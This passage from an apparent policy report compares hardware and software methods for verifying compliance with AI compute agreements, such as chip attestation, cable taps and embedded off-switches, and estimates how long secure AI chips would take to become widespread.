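| Proof of who hosts a machine | Prototypes by Rezabek and colleagues on Google's cloud and by Sakurai, whose checks take a few milliseconds | A host that both sides trust |
| Tamper-resistant enclosures | Proposals for AI servers | A design that copes with heat, repairs and false alarms |
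| Taps on a cluster's cables | A design by Cankaya and colleagues, who expect a demonstration device to take a small team a few months | A working device that both sides have examined |
| Re-running declared training | Tests by Liu and Sharma on models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters | Tests on the largest models and against a determined state |
| Operating licences | Intel's licences for extra processor features | A version for AI chips that resists their owners |
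| Embedded off-switches | Petrie's design on paper | A chip that contains them |

Most of the working examples come from cloud computing and scientific publishing, where cheating brings smaller rewards. They are good evidence that the methods are practical for honest users, but weaker evidence of how the methods would perform against a government.

New features would also take years to reach most chips. In 2024 CNAS estimated that leading firms would need 18 months to four years to make AI chips secure enough, and Ansari cites another four years for such chips to become widespread enough. If the firms started in January 2027, the chips would be widespread enough between mid-2032 and the end of 2034.

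Older chips would remain in use during this period. If the number of AI chips doubled every year and every new one had the required features, older chips would make up only an eighth of the total after three years, but they would still exist, and a secret training run needs only a small fraction of them. Inspectors would have to find the older chips and seal or monitor them, however well the new ones reported their own work.
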